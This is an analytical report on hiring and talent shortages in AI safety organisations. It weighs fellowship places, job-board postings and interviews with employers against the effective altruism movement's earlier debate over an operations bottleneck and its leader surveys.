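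Hiring staff interviewed in 2026 described a larger pool of candidates. One organisation had 670 applications for a single special-projects post. One manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed immediately qualified for the next stage. That doesn't necessarily contradict Topaz and colleagues, since people can look qualified on paper and then fail a work test. Another organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in its trials. If three quarters of the 20 failed such a test, five would be left. Candidates and employers disagree about why so few applicants get through.

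Nobody can add up the qualified applicants across employers either, because the same people may apply to several. MATS mentors ranked 1.5 people for every offer, which is fewer per place than an operations post with five qualified applicants, but this doesn't show that operations employers find hiring easier. (Mentors had no reason to rank everyone they thought capable, so 189 is a minimum.) If ten organisations each wanted a programme manager and all attracted the same five people, each would report five qualified applicants, and at least five of the posts would stay empty. Nobody has counted the distinct qualified people across many hiring rounds, which would show whether this is happening.

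### What job adverts show

Vacancies are better evidence of what employers want than training places are. Most of the analyses draw on 80,000 Hours' job board. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (80,000 Hours, 2025) reports that the board listed an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, though some of the growth may come from 80,000 Hours getting better at finding roles. Research was the skill employers asked for most.

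The largest analysis, also by Zurek, is *What 3,654 Job Postings Tell Us About Talent Needs in AI Safety* (2026), which covers postings on that board from March 2023 to March 2026. 80,000 Hours tags each posting with one or more main skills, and Zurek counted the tags. Research appeared on 1,571 postings (43%), policy on 890 (24%), operations on 702 (19%), information security on 683 (19%) and management on 512 (14%). In total, 1,061 postings (29%) had an operations or management tag, including 153 that had both.

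| Measure | Research | Other roles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the field, as Kairos and Constellation guess | A few thousand | A few hundred | About 10 to 1 |
| Fellowship places in 2026 | 2,000 to 2,500 | About 300 | About 7.5 to 1 |
| Postings on the 80,000 Hours board, 2023 to 2026 | 1,571 tagged research | 702 tagged operations | About 2.2 to 1 |

Employers' adverts are much less weighted towards research than the fellowships are. Of all the counts, this difference best supports the claim that the field trains the wrong mix of people. On older postings, the operations tag also covered strategy, but correcting for this narrows the gap only slightly, to a rough estimate of 554 operations postings and a ratio of 2.8 to one. Accountants and lawyers don't explain the result either, since only 43 postings had a finance tag and 44 a legal one.

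Other explanations are possible. Operations staff may change jobs more often than researchers, which would produce more adverts for the same number of posts. Organisations may also hire researchers straight from fellowships without advertising, and a frequently advertised job may be easy to fill. The argument from postings and training places would be almost as strong for information security, which has nearly as many postings as operations and, by Zurek's account, very few training programmes. It would be much stronger at the AI companies, which sought information security in 314 of their 645 postings and operations in only 42.

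Zurek also picked out 349 leadership postings, with titles such as director, head or chief. Just over half had a management tag and about a third had an operations tag, but only 8.6% had a research tag. Zurek concludes that turning researchers into leaders is probably not the way to fill these posts. The data don't fully support this conclusion, as Zurek partly concedes, because the tags record only a job's main skills, and a director may need to understand research without doing any.

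A job-seeker who had run operations at small businesses searched four job boards between 12 August and 17 September 2025 and found 25 generalist posts in AI safety that matched their skills. That rate implies about 250 a year, which is a rough check on Zurek's data. The 702 operations postings there average 234 a year, or about 185 after the correction. The two counts agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since 80,000 Hours' board was one of the four.

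Both are hard to reconcile with a workforce of a few hundred. If only 300 people do this work, some 200 adverts a year would mean that the field replaces or adds most of its non-research staff every 18 months. More likely, the workforce is larger, or the boards list jobs that Kairos and Constellation would not count. Either way, the 5 to 10 people hired each year from fieldbuilding programmes could fill only a small fraction of the posts. Employers must be finding the rest of their staff elsewhere or leaving posts empty, but we can't tell which from the adverts.

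The evidence conflicts on how senior the open roles are. 80,000 Hours found that most of its postings were for people with one to nine years of experience, with fewer for senior people or complete beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected all 69 roles open on 17 June 2026 from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations. It found that 46% had an explicitly senior title and only 6% were open to people early in their careers.

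The difference may come from the small sample of eight organisations, but it may also come from the counting method. A job board's records count each post once, however long it takes to fill. A count made on a single day is more likely to include posts that stay open for months. If senior posts take twice as long to fill as junior ones, they will make up a larger share of the openings on any given day than of the adverts over a year. Both results would then be consistent with senior people being the hardest to find. 80,000 Hours adds that employers often say they would love to hire people with long experience but may not advertise such jobs.

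### The missing figures

The most useful number would be how long vacancies take to fill. If the same organisations took three months to hire a researcher and nine to hire a programme manager, that would be far stronger evidence of a shortage of programme managers than any ratio of training places. Records of offers would help to explain the delay. An employer whose first three choices all take other jobs is competing for a small number of good candidates. If an employer interviews 20 people and makes no offer, either the candidates are weak or its standards are too high.

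Pay by role would show how employers respond to shortages, since organisations that can't find enough of some kind of worker usually offer more money, unless they lack the funds or prefer to wait. Zurek writes that technical posts typically pay better than fieldbuilding ones. If that is still true where organisations have money to spend, it counts somewhat against the view that another generalist is worth more to them than another researcher. Many adverts state a salary, but nobody seems to have collected them and compared similar posts. Some would be of little use anyway. A generalist post in Berkeley on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* offers 70% of what the person would earn in industry, up to a cap of roughly $300,000 to $400,000, so the pay depends on the hire's other options rather than on how hard the post is to fill.

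Zurek's list of information that somebody should publish includes the hiring needs of policy groups and whether incubators struggle to find good founders. It omits how long roles take to fill, declined offers and pay. Time to fill may be the easiest of these to obtain. AIS Hiring Snapshot already draws on employers' own hiring systems, so repeating its count every week would show how long each advert stays up. Employers would still have to say whether they filled the role, because they also take adverts down when they give up on a search.

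## What employers say in interviews

Several groups have asked people who run AI safety organisations which hires would help them most, which job adverts don't show. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is a username) held 31 interviews for MATS, lasting from half an hour to two hours each, and published the results as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. John Teichman held another 23 for MATS in the last quarter of 2025. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports what more than ten hiring managers said they look for.

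Two more accounts appeared in spring 2026. For the first, two professionals who were trying to move into operations and management jobs in AI safety approached about 20 organisations and got seven interviews and one written reply. The second was by Topaz and colleagues, who based their case for generalists partly on conversations with about 30 senior leaders over the previous six months.

| Interviews | Who answered | Who asked | Main shortage reported |
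|---|---|---|---|
| yams and colleagues, early 2024 | 31 researchers, leaders, funders and others | MATS, which trains researchers | People who run experiments; managers at groups of 10 to 30 |
| MATS, late 2025 | 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders | MATS again | Senior researchers who can supervise |
| BlueDot, undated | More than 10 hiring managers in research, policy and communications | BlueDot, which teaches introductory courses | People who can lead work independently |
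| Two job-seekers, spring 2026 | At most seven people, mainly at fieldbuilding and governance groups | People seeking generalist jobs | Experienced operators, at some organisations |
| Topaz and colleagues, to April 2026 | About 30 senior leaders | Kairos and Constellation, which train generalists | Generalists |

Interviewees tend to report shortages in their own line of work. Teichman spoke mostly to people in technical research, who wanted more researchers able to supervise. The two job-seekers sought out people in charge of operations and organisation-building, several of whom wanted more experienced operators. This pattern would be expected even if both shortages were equally bad, because a head of operations sees the effects of a missing operator every day and may have little idea whether the research team lacks a mentor. Asking the same person to rank several kinds of hire would be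 more useful. Of these studies, only the 2024 MATS interviews led to a ranking by type of organisation.

### Which organisations want managers first

To make that ranking, yams and colleagues divided people in technical safety work into three types. A Connector comes up with new research directions by linking theory to current experiments, and they gave Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research as an example. An Iterator designs and runs experiments quickly and learns from each result. An Amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but is better at communicating or managing people and projects, which makes colleagues more productive.

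Safety teams at the AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments to run, and put Amplifiers second. Groups with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators. Their founders usually supplied both the ideas and the management, and money was tight. Amplifiers came first only in groups of 10 to 30, and the need for them seemed to become strong as a group neared 20 people. Hardly anyone wanted another Connector, and one interviewee complained that there were already many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

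The pattern is plausible, since a founder who can supervise six people cannot supervise 19. But the interviewers promised anonymity and did not break down the 31 interviewees by size of organisation, so the threshold of 20 may be based on a few organisations. Ryan Kidd, who managed and edited the project, later described the 31 as leaders or hiring managers at the major AI safety labs, but the sample also included social scientists, strategists and funders, who may never have had to fill these posts.

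Employers who want to hire an Amplifier first may still want more Iterators overall. In the discussion under the report, a co-author wrote that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. If researchers really outnumber everyone else in the field by ten to one, a request for one manager per five researchers seems to support the claim of a shortage, although many managers of researchers are researchers themselves and would be counted as such in that ratio.

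The same author's rule of thumb was that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators and deserves credit for about half of what they produce, which makes the manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees. Crediting the manager with half is a convention. If ten researchers are ready to start and lack only a manager, hiring one adds everything the ten produce. If nobody is waiting, or someone already on the staff could manage them, the new manager adds much less. The author acknowledged that the estimate assumes the researchers are available, and that many organisations promote managers from within.

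A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, disputed the ranking for AI companies. In April 2024 the team had called managers the most important role it was hiring for, and expected a lack of them to limit its growth. It wanted someone who had worked in a research or engineering environment, had experience managing people and projects, and was enthusiastic about the team's agenda. Few people met all of those conditions. The report's author predicted that Anthropic would relax some of them if the shortage became severe enough, as Google DeepMind had done by having people managers as well as research leads. Much of what employers say about shortages similarly depends on how they define the job, because an employer who combines two jobs in one post will find fewer candidates than one who splits them.

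These priorities are now more than two years old, and the interviewees disagreed about future needs. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked. His impression was that the three types still made sense but that the emphasis was shifting. In late 2025 technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. They also reported growing demand for Amplifiers to run projects across several organisations and to turn technical work into action, especially in policy.

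### Amplifiers and operators

Kidd thinks Amplifiers and operators do different jobs, so demand for Amplifiers is not the same as demand for operators. Kidd discussed this at length with Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*. Kidd compares an Amplifier to a technical programme manager in the technology industry, who coordinates engineers and understands their work well enough to do some of it. Kidd thinks effective altruists have mistakenly called everything except research "operations".

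MATS's own staff illustrate the difference. According to Kidd, most of its research managers have some academic experience, some were data scientists, and a few were product managers. Its operations staff have typically worked in operations at well-run companies. Many can read machine learning papers, and some do so for fun, but they usually lack the research or engineering experience that Kidd expects of an Amplifier.

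MATS has done the most to publicise the need for Amplifiers, but it does not seem to be short of applicants for its own operations posts. Kidd told Haimes that it had recently hired 2 to 3% of those who applied, and that he saw no sign that the low status of the work was putting qualified people off. By comparison, MATS offered places on its summer 2026 fellowship to 5.7% of applicants. As with the fellowships, a low rate can mean many good applicants or very few, but Kidd described the people MATS hired as exceptional and did not complain of unfilled posts. MATS is one of the better-known employers in the field, so a small policy group may find hiring much harder.

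How hard Amplifiers are to find depends on how technical they must be. In 2024, yams and colleagues thought Amplifiers were plentiful in the wider labour market. They argued that business training teaches management and communication, and that safety organisations often succeeded in hiring Amplifiers with little previous contact with the field. They thought Amplifiers might not need special training for AI safety. But they also found that the field was recruiting too few Amplifiers from elsewhere, and that too few technical staff were moving into management, to meet demand.

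That conclusion doesn't fit well with their definition, since only a fraction of competent managers could also be useful as AI safety researchers. Kidd has described the requirement both ways. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), based on a conversation with Kidd, says that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all make excellent research managers if they have some familiarity with the research. But Kidd told Haimes that technical skills are harder to pick up on the job than operations skills, and that most people in these roles are former researchers who burned out or, like Kidd, wanted to work more with people.

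Whether the job requires a research background affects how much the field gains from each hire. If an executive coach can do it after a few months of reading, each hire adds a person to AI safety. If only former researchers can, many hires will come out of research, and the field gains only the difference between what they add as managers and what they would have added as researchers. That difference could be large for someone who has burned out or never enjoyed research.

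### The shortage of people who can supervise research

The main finding of the late 2025 interviews, according to MATS, is that technical organisations have plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them. This does not fit easily with the claim that generalists are scarcer than researchers. However much money an organisation has, each senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well. Employers therefore look for people who need almost no supervision, and rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. They turn away people they could have trained, which probably means fewer senior researchers later.

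Interviewees thought AI was adding to the problem. They said senior engineers could tell when a coding tool had produced a bad design, but juniors often accepted it and left code that somebody had to rewrite. They were describing the tools of late 2025, and better ones may need less correction. The organisations expected that in two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work, and would value judgement, skill with people and research taste (a sense of which questions are worth pursuing).

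At some of the larger organisations, senior staff had time to supervise more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. An extra mentor would not have helped there, and an extra operator would have helped only if they could change the rules.

If a lack of supervision is what limits technical research, the field most needs another experienced researcher. A chief of staff can take meetings off that researcher's calendar but can't tell a junior colleague that an experiment is testing the wrong thing. In the conversation with Haimes, Kidd called Amplifiers the dominant hiring need at organisations of 10 to 30 people, but also said that mentorship is still the main bottleneck in AI safety. Both can be true, because what organisations of that size are trying to hire for can differ from what limits the whole field. But then their demand for Amplifiers doesn't establish that generalists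 are the binding constraint.

The 2024 interviews gave a different answer to a similar question. yams and colleagues investigated a claim they often heard, that AI safety was mainly short of research leadership, and found it only partly right. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations that wanted more leadership time, and even there skill with people often mattered more than research insight. Some interviewees noticed that candidates with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, and preferred to hire someone who worked well with others and let the existing leaders supply the vision. The fellowships have grown a great deal since then, so by late 2025 there may have been more juniors for each senior researcher to supervise. The two samples also differed, and with 31 and 23 interviews, that alone could explain the different answers.

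The two shortages overlap in research management. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research management as one way for senior researchers to mentor juniors, and describes research managers as particularly hard to find. The arrangement at MATS shows how a research manager can save a mentor time. By default, a fellow and a mentor meet for half an hour a week and discuss only the research. The research manager helps with almost everything else, including keeping the project on schedule, resolving conflicts and planning what the fellow does after the programme. According to one description of the job, a research manager supports about five mentors and 15 to 20 fellows.

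Suppose five senior researchers can each spare four hours a week for supervision, and each junior needs two hours. Together they can supervise 10 juniors. If a research manager takes over half of the supervision, each junior needs only one hour from a senior researcher, and the same five can supervise 20. The manager has added as much capacity as five more senior researchers would. But if most of the supervision requires scientific judgement and the manager can take over only a quarter of it, the five can supervise 13, and the manager has added about as much capacity as one and a half senior researchers.

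Nobody has published the real proportions, and they probably vary with the type of research. They will also differ between a fellowship, where the mentor often works somewhere else, and a research group whose members share an office. Still, a good research manager could plausibly be worth more than one extra mentor. But research managers do not supply research taste, which emerged from the late 2025 interviews as perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to teach. The argument also gives no reason to hire recruiters, event organisers or heads of operations.

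### How widespread the shortage of operators is

Topaz and colleagues claim more than either MATS study. They say senior people consistently tell them that the hardest roles to fill are not research roles, and conclude that generalists are the field's binding constraint. They do not give their questions or say how many of the 30 leaders agreed. They also draw on two years of running training programmes and on their own hiring, so it is hard to know how much of the conclusion comes from the conversations.

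Topaz and colleagues explicitly decline to rank generalists' impact above that of researchers, but they think the field is getting smaller returns from additional researchers, especially those outside the top tenth in ability, and that there are now more good ideas than people able to carry them out. Their view is closer to that of MATS than the headline suggests, since both think one more ordinary junior researcher adds less than one might hope. They disagree about what is missing. MATS thinks it is a senior researcher to supervise the junior, while Topaz and colleagues think it is someone to organise the work.

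They also think the supply of generalists has shrunk. They say fewer people aim for these jobs now because of worry that advanced AI will arrive soon, the growth of research programmes and the loss of some older entry points. They give no figures for this, and none of the other interviewers seems to have asked about it.

The two job-seekers' findings were more mixed. They asked how organisations find and judge candidates, which roles are hardest to fill and whether the whole field is short of generalists. Twelve of the roughly 20 organisations responded. One of the seven interviews was a second conversation with the same person, so the findings come from seven people at most. Several interviewees had found open hiring rounds ineffective for generalist roles. One, who matches candidates with employers, said that about half of the roles they fill in a year are close to AI safety operations.

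Some employers complained that their adverts had drawn few applicants, while Topaz and colleagues describe hundreds for each post. The employers may differ in how well known they are or where they advertise. Both end up without a suitable candidate, but an employer with ten applications has to find more people, while one with 500 has to work out why it rejects nearly all of them.

A leader at a small, established research group said that operations hiring was not among its main difficulties, and that it had filled its most recent operations need through a referral. This counts against a shortage that affects every organisation. It is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because the person hired may have left another AI safety organisation, which would then have a post to fill.

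The job-seekers set out four interpretations of what they had heard. The field may have a continuous shortage across the board. It may have three separate problems that look like one: employers can't find people who meet their standards, candidates can't find a way in, and funders can't find organisations with the staff to grow. Shortages may be local and temporary, starting when someone leaves and ending once a referral fills the post. Or they may affect only particular roles at particular stages of an organisation's growth. The job-seekers thought their evidence fitted the first three interpretations and gave limited support to the last.

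The other interviews support the last reading. In 2024 the need for managers depended on the size of the organisation, and a type of hire that came first at 20 people was unnecessary at eight. Anthropic's interpretability team struggled to find managers for research, while MATS could choose among operations candidates. If the shortage depends on size and role, a field with many organisations approaching 20 people will report a severe shortage, which may ease once they have made their first few management hires. That would also explain why one small group could call the problem solved while others of a different size could not.

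Experience seems to matter more than the type of role. The people who spoke to BlueDot wanted recruits who could lead a project from the start, whether in engineering, research, communications or policy. Most of their organisations had fewer than 50 staff and could not match the salaries of large technology companies. Kidd told 80,000 Hours that the field lacks executives, and that someone who has managed and expanded a team of more than 30 could help a leading organisation even with little direct experience of AI. The job-seekers heard that there were plenty of motivated junior generalists but too few senior ones. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, drawing on five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff, reports that employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find people who are only one or the other. Leaders whom Barnes surveyed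 in 2025 also had trouble finding chiefs of staff.

So researchers and operators may both be scarce at the senior end and plentiful at the junior end. This would explain much of why Topaz and colleagues disagree with MATS, since each could be describing a shortage of experienced people in the work they know best. Topaz and colleagues think that able junior people could learn to fill many of these posts fairly quickly. But the remedy is less obvious if the shortage is of senior people, because a three-month programme can't give someone ten years of managing people, though it may well be enough for a junior programme manager.

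Several of the people the job-seekers interviewed thought a competent senior professional from another field could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist roles in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired somebody with no AI safety background to manage its relations with outside institutions. That person had learnt enough within weeks and gone on to have a large impact.

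The interviewees disagreed about research managers, and one insisted that a strong project manager would struggle without a research background. A commenter who had run a small AI safety organisation doubted that weeks would be enough for anyone without a lot of individual mentoring. The commenter pointed out that people in the field see the problem in very different ways, and that a newcomer can easily think they understand those views after reading a summary. The commenter thought an employer could still hire an outsider for a narrow job such as accounting, but might have to limit how far that person could rise. On this view, an operator from outside may do well at first but run into difficulty when the job begins to involve strategy.

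### Missing procedures

One person the job-seekers interviewed suggested that organisations lack procedures as much as they lack people, such as written processes, handovers when staff leave, systems for keeping knowledge, and measures of whether the organisation is succeeding. Others described the consequences unprompted. One worked at a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to contact a series of former staff to reconstruct them.

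If operators often leave without recording what they have learned, hiring more of them will help less than employers expect. Suppose an operator spends six months working out how an organisation pays its contractors, runs its events and reports to its funders, then leaves after two years without writing any of it down. The next operator has to work it all out again. A quarter of each operator's time goes on learning the same things, and the organisation will seem short-staffed even when the post is never empty. Records that cut the six months to one would add the equivalent of about a fifth of an operator.

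But somebody has to write the procedures, and experienced operators are the most likely to know how. The job-seekers thought the two problems might reinforce each other, because organisations without good systems find it harder to attract and keep good staff. They called this a hypothesis and did not know which problem comes first. It suggests that one senior operator could help by setting up basic systems for several small organisations in turn, without any of them having to compete for a permanent head of operations. None of these studies compared organisations with and without good procedures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

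### Who benefits from the answers

Almost everyone who has published interviews on this question has something to gain from the answer. MATS trains researchers, and it concluded in its late 2025 study that fellowships are crucial in helping employers judge candidates. The study's recommendations also suit a research programme. They include longer evaluations, standard references from mentors and practice on large codebases, but nothing aimed at training managers. MATS also employs research managers, so when Kidd tells 80,000 Hours readers that research managers are a "substantial bottleneck", the claim also helps MATS recruit.

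The 2024 finding that growing organisations most wanted Amplifiers is somewhat more credible because it was inconvenient for MATS, which was not set up to produce them. MATS still chose to favour Iterators in selection, because they are easier to identify, train and place, but it tried not to select against Amplifiers.

Kairos and Constellation may have started their residency for generalists because of what the 30 leaders told them. If so, the programme is a sign that they believe the leaders. Outsiders can't check, because the post does not name them. BlueDot concluded that capable newcomers mainly lack context and recommended its own free 30-hour course.

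The two job-seekers had perhaps the most personal stake. The one who had counted generalist posts on four job boards had been trying to enter AI safety full time since July 2025. The other had led technology teams and was looking for a role between research and operations. The two had already considered starting a specialised fellowship for people like themselves. They disclosed all of this at length, avoided asking about possible solutions, and reported the views of the leader who disagreed with them. They also noted that people with a hiring problem have more to say about it than people without one, which may have affected who agreed to talk.

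The studies are hard to combine because the interviewees are anonymous. Anonymity probably made them franker about their own organisations, but nobody can tell how many of them spoke to more than one interviewer. The samples, including Zurek's five, add up to a little over 100 conversations, but the number of different people could be much smaller. The interviewers also influence one another. Kidd, Topaz and both job-seekers commented on a draft of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, in which Zurek warns that much of the published evidence comes from Kidd and MATS. After the 2025 interviews, Kidd said that Amplifiers were the dominant need at mid-sized organisations. This matched the 2024 ranking and may not have been new evidence. The job-seekers say they learnt of the post by Topaz and colleagues only when they had nearly finished their own, so their results are more independent than most.

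Several commenters suggested evidence that would depend less on employers' opinions. One proposed totalling what organisations spend on each kind of role, which might reveal more than asking them about their current problems. Another, writing about the 2024 report, pointed out that existing organisations are a poor guide to whether the field needs more Connectors, because asking them is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The same objection applies to founders, because organisations that do not yet exist cannot report vacancies.

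AI companies and policy groups are largely missing from these interviews. According to the 2025 interviews, the companies separate safety research from building safety measures into their products. They mostly give the product work to their own engineers, since it requires senior software skills and familiarity with internal systems. We can learn little from this about whether their safety teams lack operators or programme managers. The MATS interviewers left policy groups out of the 2024 analysis because they weren't confident they had enough data, and Teichman spoke to only a few people in policy a year and a half later.

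The few policy groups interviewed mainly wanted people who had worked in government. They said that many technically strong candidates did not understand how agencies differ or how Congress makes policy, and that reading alone could not teach them. The jobs also require writing for non-experts and working with people who disagree. Teichman wrote afterwards that many of these roles broadly fit the Amplifier type, though with more variation than the label suggests. If so, policy groups may be competing with research organisations for some of the same people, though someone who knows how to get a bill through a committee would not necessarily make a good research manager.

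## Surveys of leaders and an earlier shortage of operations staff

Effective altruism (EA) had a similar debate about operations staff eight years before AI safety did. In March 2018 Benjamin Todd and Roman Duda of 80,000 Hours published an article calling operations management "one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism". By the end of 2019 applicants had complained publicly about how hard EA jobs were to get, 80,000 Hours had told readers to be careful with the phrase "talent gaps", and a group with a grant to train operations staff had dropped the plan.

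### The evidence behind the 2018 article

A revised version of the article is available as 80,000 Hours' *Operations management*. It draws on testimony from 12 people who had worked in operations, eight of them at institutes concerned with catastrophic risks, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. Much of the testimony therefore came from institutes that worked at least partly on AI.

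Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who helped hire operations staff at FHI, said that a typical project manager there raised about $1 million a year in grants. He also thought that an early AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, which took mostly operational skill to organise, had probably mattered more than any single piece of recent research. 80,000 Hours reported that MIRI's operations team let researchers spend more than 95% of their working time on research. That is about what an operator was assumed to be able to achieve in the earlier example of 12 researchers.

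The article's other main evidence was a survey that 80,000 Hours ran mostly at the August 2017 Leaders Forum, a yearly meeting of people who run EA organisations. 80,000 Hours published the results in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). The 38 respondents said which skills they wanted more of. For their own organisations, 20 named generalist researchers, 15 named management and 10 named operations. For the movement as a whole, operations ranked behind policy expertise, good judgement, management, AI expertise and public campaigning.

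*Operations management* lists operations third among the roles that leaders most often said they needed. But this ranking counts only answers about leaders' own organisations, and it leaves out broad answers such as good judgement, as well as mathematicians and statisticians, whom 10 leaders had also named. The survey showed demand for operations staff, and one leader wrote, "We desperately need top-notch operations people." But it did not show that operations was the movement's most pressing need, or close to it.

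Leaders also estimated how much money would have made up for a typical recent hire being unavailable for three years. The median was $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. These answers covered every kind of job, so 80,000 Hours asked two managers about operations in particular. Kyle Scott, of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, gave $300,000 for a good junior hire and $5 million for a senior one. Snyder-Beattie put an excellent hire towards the top of the survey's range. Two estimates, both from people who managed operations staff, are weak evidence.

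The explanation for the shortage was more convincing than the figures. Funding had grown faster than the workforce, and organisations growing from five staff to more than 30 needed systems they had done without. The movement attracted philosophers and programmers, and colleagues rarely noticed operations work unless it went wrong. 80,000 Hours thought hiring people from the private sector who did not share the movement's aims usually failed, except in areas such as accounting and law. But it told readers that a background in operations was useful but not necessary, which made the jobs sound open to able graduates who had never run anything.

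### What applicants found

In November 2018, 80,000 Hours published a correction, *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, and accepted part of the blame for the confusion. It said that a skill is often a bottleneck because few people have it, so most applicants will still fail. If a typical hiring round accepts 1 to 10% of applicants, an employer three times as keen to hire would accept only 3 to 30%. It also reported that some posts now drew so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart, though the same posts would have been hard to fill two years earlier. It did not say whether these were operations posts.

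For AI, the correction listed four specific needs instead of talent in general. Three were machine learning researchers interested in safety, strategy researchers, and policy experts who could work in government. The fourth was operations staff who understood the long-term issues around AI and could run an academic institute or a nonprofit with fewer than 50 people. AI safety employers in 2026 describe much the same kind of operations staff.

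The correction came too late for some people. In *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, which was circulating by February 2019, a pseudonymous applicant describes applying for 20 posts, withdrawing from three and receiving no offers. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work.

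At least six of the completed applications were for operations jobs, including chief of staff to the philosopher Will MacAskill, head of research operations at an Oxford institute, and three posts managing academic projects. The author spent about 95 hours on the six and reached the final stage for four. If the employers hired someone else for those four posts, each post had at least two serious candidates, which does not suggest a desperate shortage. But the author does not say whether anyone got the jobs, and the author's experience was in research and hospitals.

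A commenter on the account had done better. This person had started two EA groups and worked part-time for about a year on research and operations for a family foundation. In spring 2018, on a referral from Open Philanthropy, they attended an event that the Centre for Effective Altruism held for people interested in operations. After about 70 hours of interviews and tests and a 60-hour work trial, they got a job at the Centre, which had roughly as many openings as people on trial. An AI safety research centre in Berkeley also offered them a job, which they thought had attracted very few candidates. In these two cases, some relevant experience and a referral seem to have mattered more than an outstanding academic record.

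*The career and the community* (2019) called "talent-constrained" a very misleading phrase that had left talented people, particularly recent graduates, jobless and disillusioned with the movement. The person who ran Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruitment of research analysts said that plenty of talented people were available, but that the funder was not good at putting them to work. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, by agent18, reported that Peter Hurford of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had no trouble finding junior staff and was turning away strong senior applicants too. Founders were harder to find, at least briefly. The incubator Charity Entrepreneurship filled only 17 of about 20 places in 2019, but received more than ten times as many applications the following year.

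The best evidence on operations comes from a training camp that EA Norway, the movement's national group, planned and then cancelled. The group began studying the operations bottleneck in autumn 2018, decided to run a camp for recruits, and won a grant for it in March 2019. *An update on Operations Camp 2019* (Chung, Evjen and Ljønes, 2019) reports that feedback in April persuaded the group to find out first what difficulties organisations were having. The group then dropped the camp because, Evjen and Ljønes wrote, recruitment was not one of the main bottlenecks. It later ran a session for people already working in operations. EA Norway had money for a camp and a reason to find a shortage of recruits, so its conclusion deserves more weight than the complaints of rejected applicants.

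### How the rankings changed

80,000 Hours surveyed the forum again in June 2018, three months after the operations article. In its *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018), 37 people chose up to six kinds of talent that their organisation, and the movement as a whole, would need more of over the next five years. Operations now came first overall. Twenty leaders named it for their own organisation, twice as many as the year before, and 21 named it for the movement.

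Growing organisations probably did need more operations staff by then. But 80,000 Hours had just spent three months publicising the shortage, and three of the 37 respondents worked there. 80,000 Hours noted that the result was consistent with its article, but reading that article may have influenced some of the leaders' answers.

In mid-2019 the organisers asked 56 people the same question, 33 of whom replied, and operations fell to sixth. After adjusting for the number of respondents and answers, they calculated that operations had 16 fewer mentions than in 2018, when it had 41. They suggested that the movement might have begun to reduce the shortage. More leaders named operations as a need of their own organisation than of the movement as a whole, so some may have wrongly assumed that other organisations had solved the problem.

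Management remained near the top in 2019. Among other limits on their organisations, leaders most often mentioned a lack of capacity to manage and train new staff. One said their organisation could hire more researchers if it could supervise them better, and technical employers told MATS something very similar in late 2025.

| Survey | Respondents | Operations | Management | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
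| 2017 | 38 | Joint 5th | Joint 2nd | Generalist researchers joint 2nd |
| 2018 | 37 | 1st | 2nd | Generalist researchers 3rd |
| 2019 | 33 | 6th | Near the top | Near the top |
| 2024 | 25 | Not among the four skills singled out | Among the four | Many technical skills rated lower |

The 2017 and 2018 rankings combine leaders' answers about their own organisations with answers about the movement. The event's organisers have surveyed attendees every year but published only some of the results, according to the EA Forum's history of the event, which became the Meta Coordination Forum in 2022.

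Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* instead asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 7, how valuable it would be for the movement to recruit people with each skill over the next five years. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8 and philosophical training 3.0. The survey report also highlighted management, government and policy expertise, and media and public engagement. Respondents disagreed less about operations than about most skills. Leadership ranked first, but this may not be a change, because the 2017 list did not include it. The closest option in 2018 was founding and entrepreneurship, which came seventh.

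Only 25 of the 39 people at the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024* (2024) answered the survey. Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism also emailed a shorter version to about 100 other organisations and got seven replies, though many of the emails probably went to junk folders.

None of these rankings is specific to AI safety. In 2018, 19 leaders said that the movement needed more technical AI expertise and 21 named operations, but many of the leaders surveyed worked on animal welfare, poverty or building the movement itself. The organisers of the 2024 forum invited people with a particular focus on decisions about EA's branding and funding. Those respondents rated skills for the movement as a whole, although they wanted about 27% of its resources to go to AI and strongly agreed that AI safety should include many more people from outside effective altruism. *Talent Constraints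 in AI Safety* cites their high rating for leadership but says it is unclear how far that rating applies to AI safety. The four needs that 80,000 Hours listed in November 2018 are more relevant, although they were one organisation's judgement.

### What leaders' answers measure

The survey questions from 2017 to 2019 were about what organisations needed more of, which prompts leaders to consider what they already have. Philosophers came last in 2018, which 80,000 Hours attributed to a glut of them in the movement. The 2024 question was only about value. Respondents that year rated honesty as especially valuable, but this does not imply that honest people are scarce.

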